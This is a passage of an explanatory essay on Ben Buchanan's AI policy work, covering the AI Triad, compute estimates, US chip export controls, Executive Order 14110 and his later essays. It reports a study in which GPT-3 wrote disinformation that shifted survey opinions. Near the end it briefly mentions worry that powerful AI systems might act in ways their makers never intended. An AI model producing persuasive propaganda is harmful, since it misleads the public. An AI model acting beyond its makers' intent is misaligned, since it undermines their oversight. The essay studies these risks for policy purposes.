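By September 2018 Buchanan was teaching at Georgetown University. He later became a senior fellow at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre founded in 2019. In August 2020 CSET published his *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, in which he turned the three pillars into a framework for policy.

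In the opening on CSET's website, Buchanan says one sentence captures everything policymakers need to know: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He acknowledges that computer scientists have long divided the subject into computing power, algorithms and data. His contribution is to argue that each input gives governments something different to act on, and that the inputs' relative importance changes as the technology does.

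Algorithms are the procedures a system uses to learn and make decisions. Buchanan explains them much as the primer does, through supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Since people invent algorithms, the related policies concern talent, such as educating researchers and letting foreign researchers immigrate and stay.

Data are the examples from which the system learns. Governments can open their own datasets to researchers. They can also set limits, because data may reveal private information or carry past prejudices into future decisions. This part of the framework is closest to the 2017 recommendations.

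Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity used to train or run a system. The primer had mentioned it only in passing. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a companion article for Foreign Affairs that summer, Buchanan complained that policymakers treated it as "a boring commodity". He cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute behind the largest AI projects had grown by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018. That is about 18 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Improvement in chips at the usual rate, one doubling every two years, would explain only about a sixfold increase. The rest came from using many more chips at once, running them for longer, and designing them for machine learning.

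Buchanan's policy tools for compute were funding for chip research, cheaper access for universities, and export controls, preferably on the machines that make chips. Few academics could afford to train the largest models, and he feared that research would move to a handful of rich companies. Congress took a step towards cheaper access in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The act led to a task force on a shared national resource that would give researchers compute and data, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI-Ready Open Data* describes.

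Buchanan's main example of the three inputs working together is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had announced that May. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them, then built a network with 175 billion parameters to predict the next word and trained it on powerful computers for days. According to CSET's text, GPT-3 wrote some passages that 88 per cent of readers took for human work. The figure is correct, but it overstates how well GPT-3 did overall because it comes from the one news article that readers found hardest to identify as machine-written. Across all the articles in OpenAI's test, readers were right about 52 per cent of the time, which is still barely better than guessing.

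### Was compute really more important than data?

The Foreign Affairs article was subtitled "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance", although Buchanan had told Congress two years earlier to think about data first. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast recorded in late 2025, he said he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power mattered so much. His two main reasons were an early 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI, which showed that language models improve predictably as their size, data and compute grow, and GPT-3, which suggested that large investments on this basis would pay off.

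A rough formula shows why compute looked so important. Training a language model takes about

C ≈ 6 · N · D

calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter needs about two calculations to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ calculations. A computer that performed a quadrillion calculations a second would need ten years. That matches the figure in Buchanan's article, while the triad paper's "quadrillions of calculations" is too low by a factor of many millions.

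The formula also shows what is wrong with "not data". Training the same model on twice as much text takes twice as much compute, so a country with few chips cannot make full use of plentiful data. A shortage of data would also limit what a country with plenty of chips could train. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, correcting Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and add only a little text. For roughly the same compute, their model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat an older one with four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Buchanan qualifies the subtitle in his text, where he calls data and algorithms critical but of little use without compute.

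His argument is stronger as a claim about which input governments can best control than as a claim about which input matters most. Text is easy to copy and an algorithm can be described in a short paper, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and many co-authors (2024) develop this point in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that compute is a particularly effective place to intervene.

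The change also reflects a different question, so Buchanan may have been right both times. In 2018 he was mostly asking how AI might harm Americans, which led him to focus on their personal data. By 2020 he was asking how the United States could stay ahead of China, which had a great deal of data but still imported 84 per cent of its chips.

### Uses and criticisms of the framework

The triad has had more visible influence than the primer. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, used it to explain AI in its own primer for policymakers, and the Aspen Institute (2024) urged Congress to plan public investment in AI by looking for gaps in each of the three inputs. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, made Buchanan's paper the first episode in a series of recorded course readings. A participant in its technical course wrote in a post called *The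 AI Triad and What It Means for National Security* that compute was the input they had understood least before reading the paper. The paper is mostly about national advantage, which makes it a slightly odd standard reading on AI safety, but anyone who wants to slow or monitor AI development also needs to know which inputs it depends on.

Direct criticism of the framework is hard to find, but other writers have listed the inputs differently. Srnicek (2020), in *Data, Compute, Labour*, published shortly before the triad paper, counted skilled workers as a separate input when explaining why a few firms dominate AI. Buchanan includes them under algorithms, which makes it easy to forget the engineers who run the computers and the people who label the data. The triad also leaves out electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* treats electricity as a limit on how fast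 AI can grow, and Buchanan came to agree. In the 2024 conversation at CSIS, he said current AI needs money, chips, data and electricity, and that electricity was the one he worried about for the United States.

A more serious problem is that the inputs can partly replace one another. A more efficient algorithm can achieve the same result with fewer chips, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such adaptation has already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. A later CSET brief warned that cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties made the 2012 to 2018 growth in compute unsustainable, so progress would have to come from elsewhere as well. This doesn't make the triad wrong as a description, but a policymaker who reads it as three separate lists of tools could easily expect too much from any one of them, because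 developers who run short of one input will look for ways to use more of another.

### Testing GPT-3 on disinformation

Buchanan also did experimental work at CSET. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, he and three colleagues, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, tested whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. They gave it six kinds of task, including producing many short messages on one theme, rewriting news articles with a new slant, and imitating the posts behind the QAnon conspiracy theory. It did best at the short messages, which it wrote with little human help. For longer or subtler work, it usually needed a person to guide it and choose among the results.

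The most striking test measured whether GPT-3 could change people's opinions. The researchers had it write short arguments on whether to withdraw troops from Afghanistan and whether to impose sanctions on China, and picked the ones they thought best. They showed survey respondents five of these and then asked for their opinions. In a control group, 51 per cent favoured sanctions on China and 22 per cent opposed them. Among people who had read GPT-3's arguments against sanctions, 33 per cent were in favour and 40 per cent were opposed.

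The result probably overstates what a real campaign could do. Many Americans had no firm view on sanctions, respondents gave their opinions immediately after reading the messages, and nobody argued the other side, as someone would online. The researchers also threw out the weaker messages, so they were testing what people and GPT-3 could do together. That is still a realistic threat, because choosing five good messages takes much less time than writing them. But without a comparison group that read arguments by human writers, the researchers could not tell whether GPT-3 was any more persuasive than an ordinary propagandist.

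Newer and larger studies broadly support the finding. Josh Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that articles by GPT-3 raised agreement with propaganda claims from 24 to 44 per cent among 8,221 Americans, almost as much as the original foreign propaganda did. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuade better in conversation than through a single written message.

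## Buchanan in the White House and after, 2021 to 2026

Buchanan joined the Biden White House in 2021 and stayed until January 2025. He was first director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and then White House special adviser on AI.

Sources disagree about when the second job began. The Berkman Klein Center's event notice, *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*, lists him as special adviser from 2021 to 2025. But Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) dates the post from June 2023, as did the host of the Washington AI Network podcast (2024), with Buchanan present. June 2023 is almost certainly right, and the notice seems to have applied his last title to all four years.

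Two people whom Buchanan and Miller thanked in the 2017 primer also worked on technology in the Biden White House. Tarun Chhabra handled technology and national security, and Buchanan says Chhabra taught him how to get a decision through the government. "Teddy" Collins is very probably Tantum Collins, who wrote *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) with Buchanan. The essay's byline says Collins held Buchanan's old post on the National Security Council from 2023 to 2025. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that both men belonged to the small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power was important, so Collins may have had another job before taking that post.

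### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rule covered a chip only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The performance score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

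Nvidia's A100 was banned because it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but was legal because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

A year later the department dropped the limit on data exchange and added one on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used density from the start. The new limits still allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, which has a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Its memory delivers data faster than that of the much more powerful H100. This makes the H20 good at running trained models, because a chip has to fetch a model's parameters repeatedly to generate text. Buchanan also regrets that controls on high-bandwidth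 memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, came only in December 2024, in a rule he did not work on.

Buchanan was one of several people behind the 2022 export controls. At CSIS in December 2024, he named Chhabra, Chris McGuire and himself among those who had seen the opportunity. A magazine article, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, describes Chhabra and Jason Matheny presenting the plan over breakfast to Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. Estevez recalls the White House wanting to restrict more products than his department did. Buchanan says his view was "always maximalist".

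In spring 2024 Buchanan told The Cipher Brief, in *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats*, that the controls were meant to stop China from using the technology to modernise its armed forces and oppress its people. At CSIS, Gregory Allen asked whether officials had also been thinking about the powerful general-purpose models to come. Buchanan would not speak for his colleagues but said he had had no doubt about the models' importance. He maintains that the controls make sense even to someone who doubts that AI will ever match people at most tasks. He is probably right, since a chip sold to a Chinese company can easily end up in a military laboratory. But a ban that covers a whole country's civilian industry is much easier to justify if AI itself is the strategic prize, and Buchanan plainly believed that it was.

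### The executive order and its threshold

In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems for dangers before release and publish reports on them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this promise a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Buchanan coordinated the administration's AI policy and often explained the order in public, but he did not write it alone. The Commerce Department said, in a statement carried by Newsday, that Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, had played an integral role in drafting it.

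Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the finished model against theft, and its safety test results. The usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens shows how high this threshold was. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

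6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is 38 per cent of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach it with a model of that size. GPT-3 had used roughly 1/300 of it. The order therefore targeted models that companies had yet to build.

A lower threshold, 10²³, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Such models might help someone design a pathogen. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days.

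Compute is easy to measure in advance, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Based on the smaller number, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the order's threshold, yet it competed with the best American models of the previous summer. The order could not have bound a Chinese company, but an American company could have used the same design without having to report it.

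The order required companies to report test results, but it did not require a licence or set a standard that the results had to meet. A company that reported alarming results could still release its model. Buchanan said on the Washington AI Network podcast that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". He also said that it required companies to make sure their systems were safe, which goes further than the order's text.

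In 2017 Buchanan and Miller declined to advocate regulation of machine learning programs. Whether the order departed from that position depends on what counts as regulation. At CSIS Buchanan described the administration's approach as "no AI regulation", but he had described the reporting duty to The Cipher Brief when explaining "how do we actually regulate this technology", and he later called it "our regulation" on ChinaTalk. A duty imposed by law is regulation in the ordinary sense, though this one was light. Buchanan says one chief executive estimated that complying took about one employee-day a year. Unlike the primer, the order also included a way to make unwilling companies be open.

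Buchanan argues that safety rules help a technology advance. At CSIS, he gave the example of the early railways, where trains got faster and accidents fell after companies and the government agreed on standards. He presented such standards as usually non-regulatory, but in the railways' case Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893, after many companies had put off paying for them for years.

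President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports the previous September but had not finalized it. The order's AI Safety Institute, which tests models by voluntary agreement with companies, continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ in a September 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

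### The memorandum and the rule on chips abroad

Executive Order 14110 also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, with a draft due by 26 July 2024. Buchanan said in June that his team could not miss the date. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October. In December, Buchanan said the administration had met every deadline in the order, though for the memorandum he can only have meant the deadline for the draft.

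The memorandum directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable commercial models quickly. Buchanan, who worked on it, says that many officials thought they already used AI, because they had funded research for decades and had systems for narrow tasks such as recognising objects in images. The memorandum was meant to move them to general-purpose models, which the government had neither invented nor paid for. It also forbids some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they exercise their right to free speech, or taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Late in 2025, Buchanan and Collins wrote that Trump had not yet repealed the memorandum but had made little progress in carrying it out and had removed some of the experts it depended on.

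The administration's last big measure, in January 2025, was a rule on the spread of AI chips worldwide. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy almost freely. Most other countries were generally limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 of the best chips over two years, though approved companies could buy more. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. The rule was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries or renting them there.

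Buchanan's part in this rule is not documented. A month before it appeared, he told CSIS that officials wanted to know where chips were going and who was using them, and would "probably have some thoughts on the number of chips". The rule broadly matched these remarks, but that doesn't show that he helped write it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

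### The argument over chips

Buchanan's case for the controls starts with the supply chain, in which the United States and a few allies make nearly all the equipment and designs that advanced chips require. At CSIS he called this an "extraordinarily strong" hand. He makes a fairly modest claim for the policy. Its best defence, he told ChinaTalk, is that "it buys us time", and the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used better at the start of the Second. In his view, a lead in chips helps to build the best models but does little to get them to soldiers and spies.

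Nvidia has the most to lose from the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the strongest case against them. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang personally persuaded Trump to lift a ban on selling the H20 chip to China by arguing that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it goes without them. A ban gives Huawei, China's main chip designer, a huge home market with no foreign competitor. It also pushes Chinese programmers to write for Huawei's chips, and they may never switch back.

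The Trump administration has applied similar reasoning to the rest of the world. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, justified chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by "the need to win the AI race". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, says in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) that the administration's officials think like Silicon Valley and want whole ecosystems abroad to grow around American chips. On this view, Biden's rule treated friendly countries with suspicion and encouraged them to buy from China instead. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, gives a less flattering explanation for the softer line on China: Beijing's limits on rare earth exports frightened Washington.

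Buchanan partly agrees, and counts winning the world market as one of three contests with China, alongside building the best models and using them for national security. But he and Collins reply that chips are the one thing China badly lacks. It has the engineers and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so selling it chips would remove its main obstacle. Estevez answers Huang more directly in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026). He says Nvidia can find plenty of buyers elsewhere, and American technology would only give China a foundation for its own. Huang's argument also weakened in 2025, when Trump allowed the H20 back into China and Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing evidently did not mean to stay dependent on American chips for long.

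Buchanan is less convincing on enforcement. When Allen raised reports of large-scale smuggling, he quoted a saying among Commerce officials, "you don't dam half a river". On ChinaTalk he rejected the argument that the government cannot enforce such rules, but he mainly answered that it should and could. He admits that he would strengthen enforcement if he had the time again. He also said that Nvidia had opposed the controls and "the policy stuck", which was too optimistic. Trump had already resumed H20 sales, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, whose performance score is nearly seven times the H20's.

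Biden's own commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, also had doubts. She called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and the controls mere "speed bumps", according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble*. Her view is closer to Buchanan's than it sounds, because speed bumps still slow China down. They disagree about whether the delay justifies the controls. Both sides in this debate have interests. Buchanan disclosed on ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports the controls. He had already argued for them in 2020, before he had any such tie. Support for the controls also extends beyond Democrats. David Feith, who served under Trump, defended them when he testified to a Senate committee in June 2026 for *AI and the American Dream*.

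### What the evidence of 2026 suggests

The evidence on hardware favours Buchanan. Huang said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which McGuire disputed at the time in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In January 2026 Estevez said that China was a couple of generations behind and that limits on chipmaking tools were holding it back, as Covington reports. Feith told the Senate in June that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and were falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. McGuire, Estevez and Feith have all worked on American technology policy, so they are not neutral, but Huang has a more obvious interest in the opposite view.

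The evidence on models supports Buchanan's view less well. He and Collins wrote in late 2025 that no Chinese company could yet match the best American models, but DeepSeek-V3 had already rivalled American models only about six months old. If compute were as decisive as Buchanan believes, a country so short of it should have been further behind. Chatham House argued in April 2026 that controls on chips and other hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

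Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have been renting time on Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The January 2025 rule had tried to address the same problem with country limits that covered everyone. Smuggling needs a different remedy, and in April 2026 Congress was considering one, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places.

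The November rule is too recent to judge, but it should test Buchanan's view of compute. If Chinese developers lose their rented chips and still keep pace, he will have overrated the importance of compute. Developers who rent Nvidia's chips do depend on American technology, as Huang wanted, but that gives Washington power over them only if it is willing to cut them off. It is also unclear whether protection will eventually make Huawei a serious rival everywhere, as Huang fears. So far, the controls seem to have held back China's hardware more than its models.

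### Johns Hopkins and *The Bitter Struggle*

After leaving government, Buchanan became an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a *New York Times* interview from March 2025, he told Ezra Klein that the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein was frustrated that people in AI policy say perhaps the most transformative technology in history will arrive within two or three years, but then have little to propose.

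Buchanan's essay with Collins, published that autumn, is partly an answer to this. The "grand bargain" of its title is between the government and the AI companies. The government would help the companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection against spies, who can steal a finished model and save a rival the cost of training one. In return, the companies would help the government understand AI and use it in defence and intelligence. Buchanan and Collins cite an estimate by Anthropic that AI will require 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They say the companies should pay for this power and the government should remove delays.

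The essay also shows how far Buchanan has moved on regulation. He and Collins write that if a single person could one day use AI to cause a catastrophe, the government would have to consider "sweeping regulations" on developing and using such systems, even if this slowed innovation. They mention the worry that powerful systems might cause disasters by doing things their makers never intended. On ChinaTalk, Buchanan said that government should deal with rare but extreme dangers such as bioterrorism, but should not tell companies what political views their models may express.

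His book with Collins, *The Bitter Struggle*, came out on 10 November 2026. In its description of the book, the publisher says that AI may soon outperform people at virtually every cognitive task, and that democracies must lead in it but are so far failing to put it to use. The publisher places the deepest conflict within democracies themselves, where each choice sets security against liberty or speed against caution. This language is grander than Buchanan's in conversation. A year earlier, he told ChinaTalk that he would never advise a country to bank its whole future on superintelligence or to give up the lead in AI.
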